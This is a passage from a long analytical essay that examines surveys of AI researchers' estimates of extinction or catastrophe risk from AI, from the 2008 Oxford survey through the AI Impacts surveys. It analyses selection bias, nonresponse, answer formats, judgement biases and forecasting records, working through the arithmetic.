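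The best evidence of how participants in the AGI conferences differ from other researchers concerns when they expected human-level AI, not how dangerous they thought it would be. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, collected public predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorts the predictions made since 2000 by type of predictor. The median was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, found that about 85% of the AGI researchers expected human-level AI sooner than the median AI researcher did. If the two groups had held the same views, the share would have been about 50%.

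The groups compared are small. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* counts 13 statements by AGI researchers, 16 by other AI researchers, and six each by futurists and others. One of Grace's colleagues sorted the people into these groups quickly, mostly from his own knowledge of them, and probably already knew some of their predictions. Kruel's interviews seem to have supplied 27 of the 41 statements, judging by AI Impacts' count of his interviewees in the collection. The comparison therefore partly describes the people Kruel chose and cannot serve as an independent check on them.

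People who expect human-level AI sooner can give a higher overall estimate of extinction risk, like the one in 2008, without thinking AI is more dangerous. Suppose two people both think human-level AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone by 2100 if it arrives before then. If the first gives it a 50% chance of arriving in time, roughly the view of the median person outside AI, their overall estimate should be 5%. If the second gives it a 90% chance, theirs should be 9%. Conditional estimates, like those in Müller and Bostrom's poll, avoid this effect.

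It isn't obvious whether AGI conferences attract people who are more worried about the danger or less. People who expected general AI to kill everyone might refuse to help build it, which would leave the field to those who thought it safe. Roughly 85% of those surveyed at AGI-11 expected AGI to be good for humankind, which fits that pattern. The people polled after the Oxford meetings of December 2012 put the chance of catastrophe at 24%, but they could also attend a companion conference on the risks of general AI. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) suggests that such a session attracts people who already think the effects deserve attention. According to Müller and Bostrom, only seven of the 111 participants came for that conference alone, so most had at least some interest in the technical meeting too.

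### Whom the organisers asked

Müller and Bostrom describe the researchers who pursue general AI directly as a small minority of the field, yet AGI participants gave 42% of the answers to their survey. This imbalance was common in surveys of the time. About 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded were aimed at AI or AGI researchers, and around half of those were aimed at AGI researchers.

The same people could also have answered more than one poll. Müller and Bostrom mention a "significant overlap" between the AGI-09 and Winter Intelligence groups. If two polls share respondents, similar results are weaker evidence than they would be if the second poll had asked new people.

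In a February 2013 comment on the blog post *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, the MIRI researcher Kaj Sotala called people at AGI conferences extremely self-selected. He thought Kruel's series was somewhat better because it included mainstream AI researchers. But Kruel had picked a number of the other participants because they worked on AGI, so Sotala did not consider his sample representative either.

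Müller and Bostrom ranked the TOP100 group by citations over all years, which avoids the bias of surveying a single conference but favours people with long careers. At AGI-09, six of the 21 respondents were PhD students. Differences between the two groups' answers could therefore partly reflect age, and neither group resembles the field as a whole.

Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who thought the earlier surveys gave a misleading picture, later surveyed another eminent group, 193 fellows of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He describes the survey in MIT Technology Review (2016). Eighty fellows replied, and none expected superintelligence within ten years, as AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports. Of those who replied, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never. Etzioni thought these results corrected Bostrom, but the Future of Humanity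 Institute notes that Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell compared them with the results of the 2012–2013 poll and found them similar. Asking a different set of senior researchers seems to have changed the expected dates little, and Etzioni did not ask about danger.

### Refusals and silence

Hubert Dreyfus had argued since the 1960s that AI research rested on mistakes about the human mind, and he was a keynote speaker at the 2011 PT-AI conference. When he received the questionnaire a year later, he replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He thought that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided and that even writing such questions was biased and a waste of time. He allowed Müller and Bostrom to print his reply.

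Müller and Bostrom expected some people to object to the poll, and in their letter they asked recipients to answer "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". They wrote that the results would reflect researchers' real views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion". The response rate was 31%, far short of that standard.

It is unclear whether Dreyfus's absence raised or lowered the figure for catastrophe. He doubted that the technology was coming, but the question asked people to assume that it had come. A sceptic could consistently think that such a machine was impossible but would be very dangerous if it existed. Some sceptics did take part, since about 30 respondents ticked the box for "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Refusals on similar grounds have continued. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports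 that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich read the questions in a later AI Impacts survey and declined to answer.

Most people had not replied to the survey. To find out what they thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and pressed them by personal email to respond. They left out the AGI group because it seemed biased in the opposite direction from the sceptics, and EETN because they could not tell which of its members had replied. Three people answered, one from PT-AI and two from TOP100.

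Müller and Bostrom published only how far these three people's dates for HLMI differed from those of their groups. The differences imply that the two from TOP100 gave HLMI a 50% chance by about 2025, much sooner than their group's median of 2050. The PT-AI respondent's implied date is 2083 when calculated from the group's mean and 2103 from its median, so one of the printed differences must be wrong. Both dates are decades later than the group's median of 2048. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but said the sample was too small for confidence.

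Müller and Bostrom did not report how the three people answered the question about catastrophe, so the follow-up provides no evidence on it. The follow-up was meant to address non-response, but 25 of the 28 still did not reply. A larger check would have been to compare people who answered at once with those who answered only after a reminder. Survey researchers sometimes do this on the theory that reluctant respondents resemble people who never answer. Müller and Bostrom had sent two reminders, but they published no such comparison.

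Without better evidence, arithmetic can at least set limits. The error in an average depends on the share of people who did not answer and on how far their opinions differ from those of the people who did:

Error = share not answering × (respondents' mean − non-respondents' mean)

In this poll, 379 of the 549 people did not answer. If every one of them had given catastrophe no chance at all, the error would have been 0.69 × 18, or about 12.4 percentage points, and the average for everyone would have been:

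(170 × 18% + 379 × 0%) ÷ 549 ≈ 5.6%

If all 379 had been certain of catastrophe, the same calculation would give about 75%. Neither extreme is believable, but even at the lower one, the average among those invited would be above 5%. The organisers chose which groups to invite, so this lower limit does not apply to AI researchers in general.

If the 39 AGI participants who did not answer had all said 0%, that group's average would have been 15.6% (72 × 24% ÷ 111), still almost twice the 8% average among TOP100 respondents. Nonresponse among AGI participants therefore cannot by itself explain the difference between the two groups. Nonresponse in TOP100 could explain it only if the 71 people who did not answer were far more worried than the 29 who did. In EETN, where nine in ten did not reply, the same assumption lowers the average from 6% to 0.6%, so the 6% figure is weak evidence of what Greek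 AI researchers as a whole believed.

A modest difference in willingness to reply can matter a good deal. Imagine a field of 100 people in which ten give catastrophe a 50% chance and 90 give it 2%. The true average is 6.8%. If 60% of the worried people answer a survey but only 20% of the others do, there will be six worried respondents and 18 unworried ones:

(6 × 50% + 18 × 2%) ÷ 24 = 14%

The survey's mean would be twice the field's, but the median would be 2% in both, because worried people would remain a minority in each. Selection can also distort a median, but this kind tends to distort it less than a mean such as the poll's 18%.

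A low response rate does not bias a survey's average if people's reasons for not replying, such as being busy or away, have nothing to do with their opinions. Later surveys by AI Impacts, which invited people who had published at leading AI conferences, had response rates of only 15% to 21%. They still improved on the earlier surveys in one respect, because they did not choose people for having attended an event about general AI or catastrophe.

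### Blank answers

Sandberg and Bostrom left blanks out of the 2008 medians, although they acknowledged that some might represent "a statement of zero probability rather than no opinion". Someone who thought superintelligent AI was absurd might well have skipped that row instead of writing a zero, in which case the medians exclude the lowest answers.

The size of the effect depends on how many people left the row blank. Suppose there were 40 forms, ten of them blank for extinction by AI. The median of the 30 stated answers lies between the 15th and 16th when ranked from lowest to highest. If the ten blanks really meant zero, they belong at the bottom of the ranking, and the median of all 40 lies between the 10th and 11th of the stated answers. That is their 33rd percentile, the point with a third of them below it. In general, if b is the share of blank forms, counting them as zero moves the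 median to this point among the stated answers:

(0.5 − b) ÷ (1 − b) = (0.5 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.33

Counting blank forms as zero can lower the median, depending on the spread of the answers. If 12 of the 30 people had written 1%, eight had written 5% and ten had written 20%, the median could fall from 5% to 1%. If 25 had written 5% and five had written 20%, it would stay at 5%. If half or more of the forms were blank, the median would be zero or close to it.

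Counting every blank as zero would probably be a mistake, because a person may leave a row empty when they know nothing about nanotechnology or have run out of time. The 2008 report does not give the number of blanks, but its appendix shows a dot for each answer. If all the dots can be told apart, a reader could count them in each row and see whether people skipped AI more often than war.

As Mills notes, nobody in the AGI-11 survey skipped a question, so blank answers do not affect its result. Missing numbers are a serious problem for Kruel's interviews, because the median of about 0.1% leaves out the 17 people who answered only in words. Most of them thought extinction was unlikely but did not say how unlikely.

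### Expertise or self-selection

An unusual group of respondents may also be an advantage, because people who study a hazard may know more about it. Adding people from unrelated fields to a survey of geologists about earthquakes would not make it more accurate. Goertzel and colleagues argued that the participants at AGI-09 had so much relevant expertise that their predictions deserved careful consideration. AI Impacts describes AGI researchers as possibly more biased than other AI researchers but also more knowledgeable.

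Most of the experts surveyed by Goertzel and colleagues doubted that massive funding would speed up AGI. Goertzel and colleagues thought these doubts were very likely sincere, because the experts would have received the money. By the same reasoning, it deserves some weight when AGI researchers see a large risk in their own work, because admitting the risk could reduce support for it. This reasoning does not apply to people whose job is to reduce the risk. Discussing a later series of interviews with such people, AI Impacts acknowledges that they are experts on the evidence but have an incentive to interpret it as stronger than it is.

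Alarm about a danger may be a reason people study it as well as a result of studying it. A comment under *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, an online essay, compares surveys of AI safety researchers with surveys of philosophers of religion. Most philosophers of religion are theists, but that does not show that most philosophers are. Believers may be more likely to choose the subject, though some specialists may have found the arguments for God convincing after they started.

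Grace tried to separate three explanations for the early dates given by AGI researchers. They might know more than others, they might have entered the field because they were optimistic, or they might underestimate how long their own projects would take (the planning fallacy). She considered how each would affect a graph of the predictions. Expertise might produce a narrower band of dates, selection for optimism would make the AGI group look like the most optimistic part of the wider field, and the planning fallacy might shorten everyone's expected wait by the same fraction. With so few predictions, all three fitted the data about equally well. AI Impacts suggests that the bias from selection is at most about as large as the gap between AGI and other AI researchers, roughly two decades, but there is no comparable limit for estimates of extinction.

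Better evidence would show what people believed before they studied the subject. If researchers put the chance of extinction at 2% on entering the field and at 15% five years later, study would be the likelier cause, whereas a steady 15% would point to selection. Researchers would also have to follow people who became less worried and left the field, or those who stayed would again be a selected group. The Winter Intelligence questionnaire came closest to collecting such evidence, because it recorded both earlier thought about the subject and expected outcomes. None of the three correlations that survived Sandberg and Bostrom's correction for multiple comparisons involved earlier thought. However, with 35 people, a correlation had to be above roughly 0.55 to survive, and hardly anyone at the conference was new to the subject.

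An experiment could go further by giving a random half of a group of AI researchers the main arguments on both sides, then comparing the two halves' estimates. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, took a step in this direction by asking 111 AI experts how familiar they were with safety research and how different arguments changed their views. If reading the arguments changed researchers' estimates, that would be some evidence against pure self-selection, but it would show only that the arguments were persuasive, not that they were correct.

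## Whether the respondents could know: judgement biases and forecasting record

Even a survey of every AI researcher would have collected guesses, and their reliability depends on how well people can judge risks of this kind. Psychologists had documented several systematic errors in human judgement long before 2008. In their report on the Oxford survey, Sandberg and Bostrom mention unpacking bias, the availability heuristic, optimism and pessimism, but they don't explain these biases or estimate their effects.

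### Unpacking and availability

Unpacking bias is the tendency to give an event a higher probability when somebody spells out its parts. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler demonstrated it in 1994 with Stanford students who estimated causes of death in the United States. One group estimated, on average, a 32% chance that a randomly chosen death had an unnatural cause. Another group estimated accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately, and their average estimates totaled 53%. The true figure was about 8%.

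People assign too little probability to causes missing from a list. In a 1978 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, people read a list of reasons why a car might fail to start, and gave about 8% to "all other problems". When the experimenters removed several reasons from the list, that share rose only to 14%, although it should have risen to about 47%.

The Oxford form listed AI as one of eight dangers, which probably made the AI estimate higher than if respondents had had to think of AI themselves. But the form also combined several AI dangers in one row. If it had given separate rows to a machine with badly chosen goals, a machine obeying a murderous owner and a superintelligence built for war, the answers would probably have added up to more than 5%. The direction of the bias depends on how finely a form divides the subject. The effect on unlisted dangers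 is clearer. The 19% total was only slightly higher than the sum of the listed risks, so respondents left little for anything else, and the car experiment suggests they left too little.

People who use the availability heuristic judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. In 1973 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman played people recorded lists of names. Each list had 19 famous names of one sex and 20 less famous names of the other. Of 99 listeners, 80 wrongly thought the sex with the famous names was more numerous.

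People tend to judge an event as more likely when they can easily recall examples of it. The respondents at the Oxford conference had no real case of AI trying to wipe out humanity to recall, so this availability bias may have made their 5% estimate too low. But films and novels contain many invented cases, and speakers at the conference described a series of catastrophes, which may have made the estimate too high. Nobody measured either effect, so readers can't correct the estimate for them.

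### Telling 0.1% from 5%

Very small probabilities are hard to judge even without these biases. People like round numbers. Respondents at Winter Intelligence typically rounded their dates to the decade, and Sandberg and Bostrom smoothed their graph to account for this. Rounding makes little difference to a date around 2050, but someone who thinks in whole percentages has no answer available between 0% and 1%, a range that includes both one chance in 200 and one in a billion.

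At least some of the Oxford respondents answered in fractions of a percent, because whole-number answers could not have produced a median of 0.05% for natural pandemics. Anyone who thought extinction by AI was equally unlikely could have given the same figure. This makes it less plausible that respondents wrote 5% just to mean "very small".

It is harder to know which small number is right. Suppose a forecaster calls each of a series of independent events 5% likely when the true chance is 0.1%. The mistake becomes apparent only as the events keep failing to happen. If the forecaster were right, a run of 59 events without a single occurrence would have a chance of just under 5%:

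0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

A weather forecaster can collect 59 such cases in a year or two. Nobody has watched 59 technologies that might each have killed everyone.

A low figure also requires more confidence in one's reasoning. This point comes from the Oxford lecture, and *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) develops it. For example, Tim Finin's estimate of 0.1% in the Kruel interviews is reasonable only if he was nearly certain of his reasons, or thought extinction very unlikely even if they were wrong.

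### Percentages, odds and boxes

In a 2023 report, the Forecasting Research Institute tested how much the answer format matters. In its survey of 912 college graduates, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI before 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw ten example probabilities, including a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

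The follow-up changed the format and the examples at the same time. People's estimates tend to stay close to any number they have just seen, a bias called anchoring. In a demonstration by Tversky and Kahneman, a rigged wheel of fortune stopped at 10 or 65 before people estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Their median estimates were 25% after the low number and 45% after the high one. The lightning example may have pulled answers down in the same way, but asking for a percentage may also pull them up, by making people think of numbers from 1 to 99. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers of the "1 in X" format may take 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. People filling in the X might make the same mistake.

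AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends its later surveys of AI researchers, gives several reasons not to conclude that "5%" means something tiny. As far as AI Impacts knew, the effect had appeared only once. A person who believed 0.0001% and felt obliged to write a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many researchers also gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if they all meant a minuscule figure. Finally, people who had thought a lot about the subject, and had presumably had time to compare the risk with other rare events, gave similar or slightly higher numbers.

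These arguments are good for researchers with settled opinions, but less reassuring for people who had never considered the question before being asked for a number. Nobody knows how many of the Oxford respondents were in the second group.

Specialists can also change their answers when the wording changes. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey in which some researchers gave the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened, and others gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 or 50 years. The two sets of answers should have described the same expectations, but they did not. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, describe an even larger gap in the same survey, between two questions they considered logically equivalent. The median wait for a 50% chance was 45 years for high-level machine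 intelligence and 120 years for AI outperforming humans at all jobs.

The five boxes in the Winter Intelligence and Müller and Bostrom polls may have had another effect. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that people who divide probability among listed categories drift towards equal shares, which with five boxes means 20% each. If a group really believed in a 2% chance of catastrophe but moved a quarter of the way towards an equal share, its average would be:

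0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 20% = 6.5%

That is close to the 6% and 8% that Müller and Bostrom reported for the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors. The same tendency would have lowered the figure for the AGI participants, who gave 24%. Nobody tested the poll with three boxes or seven, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### What a structured exercise adds

Careful elicitation of probabilities takes much longer than filling in a one-page questionnaire. The organisers first ask calibration questions, whose answers they know or will soon learn, to check whether events that a participant calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Participants then give reasons for their estimates, discuss them with people who disagree, and revise them. The Delphi method includes the last few of these steps. The policy workshop after the Oxford conference recommended this method to the British government.

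| Survey | Calibration questions | Reasons for estimates of harm | Organised discussion and revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2008 | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| AGI-09, 2009 | None reported | Some, in follow-up answers | None reported |
| Winter Intelligence, 2011 | One | Not requested | None |
| AGI-11, 2011 | None | Optional comments | None |
| Kruel, from 2011 | None | Often given | None, though readers commented online |
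| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | None | Optional comments | None |

AGI-09 and Kruel's interviews came closest to a structured exercise. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that 18 of the 21 AGI-09 participants completed the follow-up questions. In their own 2018 survey, they asked four calibration questions about the near future, such as whether highly automated cars would be available by the end of 2019. Four questions are too few to establish how reliable one person is, but a group's answers can show whether its members tend to expect too much or too little.

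The extra work can improve judgements on questions whose answers can be checked. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues observe in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that methods of eliciting and combining opinions vary substantially in how well they work. The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest, gave participants about an hour's reading on calibration, how often similar events had happened before, and updating. Working in teams then improved accuracy somewhat, according to the essay *two directions for research on forecasting and decision*.

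*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-month exercise in 2022 in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests, made forecasts about extinction. They deliberated in four stages, with incentives for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, particularly about AI, and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views. A day of discussion in Oxford would probably not have produced agreement either, but it could have produced a record of why people chose 5%.

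### Armstrong and Sotala's database

While Müller and Bostrom were preparing their poll, Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala examined how well people had done at a related task, predicting when human-level AI would arrive. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), they first asked whether experts should be good at this. Psychologists had found that experts judge best when a task is repetitive, can be broken into parts and, above all, gives quick feedback. Predicting AI has almost none of these features. The only clear advantage Armstrong and Sotala found was that people expect and allow some errors.

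They then used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected for the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to one year, taking the midpoint when someone gave a range and the year by which they put the probability at 50% when someone gave probabilities. The experts' predictions often differed by fifty years.

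Armstrong and Sotala's data did not support the popular theory that researchers predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. The data better fit the joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were indistinguishable from non-experts and showed no sign of adding anything.

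That conclusion rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data did not classify anyone as an expert or non-expert. The 62 "expert" entries were evidently those marked "expert authority" in a column about how the predictor had reached the date. An expert who gave a detailed argument could therefore be counted as a non-expert, and Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Rodney Brooks and others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

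Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by type of person. The share that put AI 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% for AGI researchers, 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. The groups clearly differ, though the numbers are small. The difference does not show which group was right. The correction removed the evidence that experts predict no better than outsiders, but it did not provide evidence that they predict better.

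The resemblance to failed predictions is weaker evidence than it looks, because only predictions whose dates had passed by 2012 could have failed by then, and that excludes long-range ones. The argument about feedback still holds because it does not depend on the spreadsheet, and it applies even more strongly to extinction.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the dataset with 65 predictions. The cleaned version leaves out duplicates, as well as survey results that the original had counted as single predictions. The median predicted date stayed at 2030. Surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people, perhaps because people with exciting views are more eager to publish them. Bostrom suspected the same of people who write books about threats to humanity.

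### Watson, wars and a pandemic

One question on the Winter Intelligence survey was settled soon afterwards. It asked how likely IBM's computer Watson was to beat human champions at Jeopardy, an American quiz show, a month after the conference. Watson won. The respondents' median estimate of its chance had been 64.5%, with answers ranging from 30% to 90%. One person claimed that Watson had already won, having confused a training match with the real one.

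This is a small point in the group's favour. The result supports the median over an uninformed guess of 50% by 0.645 ÷ 0.5, or about 1.3 to 1. It doesn't refute the person who said 30%, since things with a 30% chance happen three times in ten. Even with 100 such questions, luck alone could easily move the share of correct answers five percentage points either way. A quiz match a month away, between known opponents under fixed rules, also has little in common with the long-run effects of a machine nobody has built.

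Two of the 2008 forecasts can also now be checked against events. Respondents gave a 98% chance that wars would kill at least a million people in total before 2100, and wars in Syria, Ethiopia, Ukraine and elsewhere have since done so. They gave a 60% chance that a natural pandemic would kill a million. Covid-19 killed that many within a year, but its origin is still disputed, and a virus altered in a laboratory might fall under a different question in the survey.

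The 60% looks low even without hindsight. Influenza pandemics in 1918, 1957 and 1968 had each killed about a million people or more. At the same rate of three a century, the chance of at least one in 92 years is:

1 − e^(−3 × 0.92) ≈ 0.94

Respondents may have expected modern medicine to do better, or they may not have consulted the record. If they were this far off on a danger with a well-known history, there is little reason to expect precise estimates of human extinction from AI, which has no such history.

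### The dates in the 2012–2013 poll

Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave median dates of 2022, 2040 and 2075 for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine able to do most human professions. The first date passed without such a machine, as someone who gives a 10% chance should expect. Drawing a straight line between the first two dates gives about a 19% chance of one by the end of 2026, so not having one by then would count only slightly against the poll. The 2040 estimate cannot be judged yet.

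Later evidence suggests that 2040 was not absurdly early. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament have already proved too cautious about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. But the poll's definition covers most professions, including nursing and building work, which need skills that a mathematics competition doesn't test.

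### Scoring a forecast of extinction

Between the 2008 conference and late 2026, humanity survived 18 of the 92 years that the Oxford survey covered. Suppose one person had put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 5%, another at 50%, and both had spread the risk evenly over the period. Their probabilities of surviving this long were:

5% forecast: 1 − 0.05 × (18 ÷ 92) ≈ 0.990

50% forecast: 1 − 0.50 × (18 ÷ 92) ≈ 0.902

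Survival to 2026 is therefore about 1.1 times as likely under the 5% forecast as under the other (0.990 ÷ 0.902). An observer who began with equal confidence in the two would now give the 5% forecast a weight of 52% and the other 48%. If both forecasters had expected all the danger to come after 2030, survival to 2026 would give no reason to prefer either.

Humanity's survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence about which estimates of extinction risk were better. It would favour an estimate of 5% over one of 50% by only 1.9 to 1 (0.95 ÷ 0.5), and 0.1% over 5% by about 1.05 to 1. Extinction would favour 50% over 5% by 10 to 1, but no one would be alive to compare the estimates.

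Conditional estimates are even harder to score. Nobody can test Müller and Bostrom's 18% until high-level machine intelligence exists, and their question set no date by which the consequences had to appear. Shane Legg's "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" is easier to test because he limited it to the year after human-level AI, but humanity's survival through that year would be consistent with both figures.

An indirect test is to see who forecasts well in the short run and give their views on extinction more weight. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with the 38 tournament questions settled by 2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and the correlations between a person's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero.

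## Whether the figures agree with one another and with later surveys

Events may never show which of the early estimates was best, so the remaining check is whether separate groups gave the same figure. The median for extinction by AI was 5% at Oxford in 2008, and AI Impacts got medians of 5% from published AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But these groups answered different questions, and the latest AI Impacts survey, published in September 2026, has a median of 10%.

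### The early figures side by side

| Survey | Figure | Outcome | Condition | Time limit | Statistic | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2008 | 5% | Human extinction by superintelligent AI | None | Before 2100 | Median | Participants in a conference on catastrophes, number unknown |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 19% | Strongly negative outcome rated over 60% likely, whoever the developer | AI able to pass the Turing test | None reported | Share of people | 21 conference participants |
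| Winter Intelligence, 2011 | Chart only | "Extremely bad/existential catastrophe" | Human-level AI | None | Averages | 35 conference participants |
| AGI-11, 2011 | About 15% | AI not a net benefit | AI arrives (implied) | None | Share of people | 60 conference participants |
| Kruel, from 2011 | About 0.1% | Human extinction | Self-modifying AI, not provably safe | Varied | Median | Nine interviewees who gave numbers |
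| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | 18% | "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" | HLMI exists | None | Mean | 170 answers from four groups |

The 5% from 2008 and the 18% from 2012–2013 neither confirm nor contradict each other, because they differ in every column of the table. The figures from AGI-09 and AGI-11 are counts of people, not probabilities of harm.

Only the Oxford survey and Kruel's interviews were about extinction alone, and their medians differ by a factor of 50. Kruel's interviewees gave the lower figure, even though they were told to assume that AI is built and the Oxford respondents were not. For the same period, a consistent person's estimate with that assumption cannot be lower than their estimate without it. The most likely reason for the difference is that Kruel interviewed different people, mostly academics who answered by name, though his changes to the time limit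 also make the comparison rough.

### Converting 18% into a figure for this century

To compare the 18% with the 5%, a reader has to turn it into an overall estimate for the period before 2100. The obvious method is to multiply the 18% by the chance that HLMI arrives in time. Müller and Bostrom's median respondent was 90% confident of HLMI by 2075, so 0.9 seems a reasonable value. A reader can do the same with the mean of about 7% for the Greek researchers and most-cited authors combined:

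All four groups: 0.9 × 18% ≈ 16%

Greek researchers and most-cited authors: 0.9 × 7% ≈ 6%

The first result is three times the Oxford median and the second is close to it. These results don't show that established researchers agreed with the Oxford participants, because the calculation depends on false assumptions.

The 0.9 has a deadline but the harm does not, so a catastrophe in 2130 would count towards the 18% but not towards the Oxford figure. The outcome is also wider than extinction. Suppose that a quarter of the catastrophe risk falls after 2100, and that people survive in half of the earlier cases. The figure for all four groups then becomes:

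16.2% × 0.75 × 0.5 ≈ 6%

With this correction, the full sample's figure now agrees with Oxford's, while the established researchers' figure falls to about 2.4%. Müller and Bostrom did not ask about either correction, so a reader can make the figures agree or disagree by choosing the numbers used to correct them.

The calculation also multiplies a median by a mean, and the result is neither the group's median nor its mean. Multiplying two means can also give the wrong answer. Suppose one person is certain of HLMI by 2100 and gives catastrophe a 30% chance if it comes, while another puts these chances at 20% and 6%. Their averages are 60% and 18%, which multiply to 10.8%. But their individual overall estimates are 30% and 1.2%, which average 15.6%. Multiplying averages gives too low an answer when the people who think HLMI is most likely also give the highest chance of catastrophe if it comes.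 In the poll, the AGI participants had the earliest median date for HLMI and the highest estimate of catastrophe. However, the 0.9 may be too high, because it leaves out the people who answered "never" and assumes that nothing disrupts scientific work.

### One set of opinions, two headline figures

The choice of statistic could account for much of the gap between 5% and 18%. Suppose nine people give these answers, in per cent:

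0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 50, 80

Someone reporting the median of 5% would say that the typical respondent saw a small risk, but the mean is 17%, which would put the group's estimate at about one in six.

In its 2022 survey, AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers a question much like Müller and Bostrom's. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) reports a median of 5% for the worst outcome and a mean of 14%. If Müller and Bostrom's answers were skewed to the same degree, their mean of 18% would imply a median of about 6% (18 × 5 ÷ 14). This is a guess based on another group's answers, but 6% is closer to the Oxford figure than 18% is.

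### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace has led four AI Impacts surveys of people who publish at leading AI venues, drawing on two venues in 2016 and 2022 and on six afterwards. She and her colleagues kept Müller and Bostrom's five outcomes but redefined HLMI as a machine able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They also changed the example after "extremely bad" from "existential catastrophe" to "human extinction".

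In 2022 they added direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version was about future AI advances in general, and another about harm from people's inability to control advanced AI. A third, added in 2023, repeated the general question with a limit of 100 years. Each respondent got only one version, chosen at random. AI Impacts lists these medians:

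| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming HLMI exists | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | Not asked | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from inability to control AI | Not asked | 10% | 10% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | Not asked | Not asked | 5% |
| People in the survey | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |

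None of these questions matches the Oxford one. They cover outcomes broader than extinction, and only one has a deadline, which is 2123 rather than 2100. If the researchers had held the same opinions as the people at Oxford, they should have given higher figures, because their questions covered more kinds of disaster and, in most versions, set no time limit. Equal answers therefore imply that either opinions differed or people did not adjust their numbers to the question.

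The AI Impacts results contain a clearer sign of the second possibility. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet in both years, the median for loss of control was twice the median for AI advances overall. Respondents were randomly assigned to the two versions of the question, which makes the groups similar, so the wording must have affected the answers.

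The fourth survey is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, named for the number of people whose answers it analysed. According to a summary by the Hungarian news site Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024, after writing to 19,874 addresses and receiving 2,052 replies. The median estimate for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances was 10%, double the 2023 figure, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three direct questions, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

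The doubling of the median in a year does not mean that researchers became twice as worried. Most people answer in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% for a long time and then jump. Suppose that in a group of 100, 40 people answer below 5%, 15 answer exactly 5%, and 45 answer 10% or more. The median is 5%. If six of the 15 switch to 10%, then 51 people are at 10% or above and the median becomes 10%, although the mean has risen by only 0.3 percentage points. The actual mean for the general question rose by about an eighth, from 16.2% in 2023, as quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), to 18.3%.

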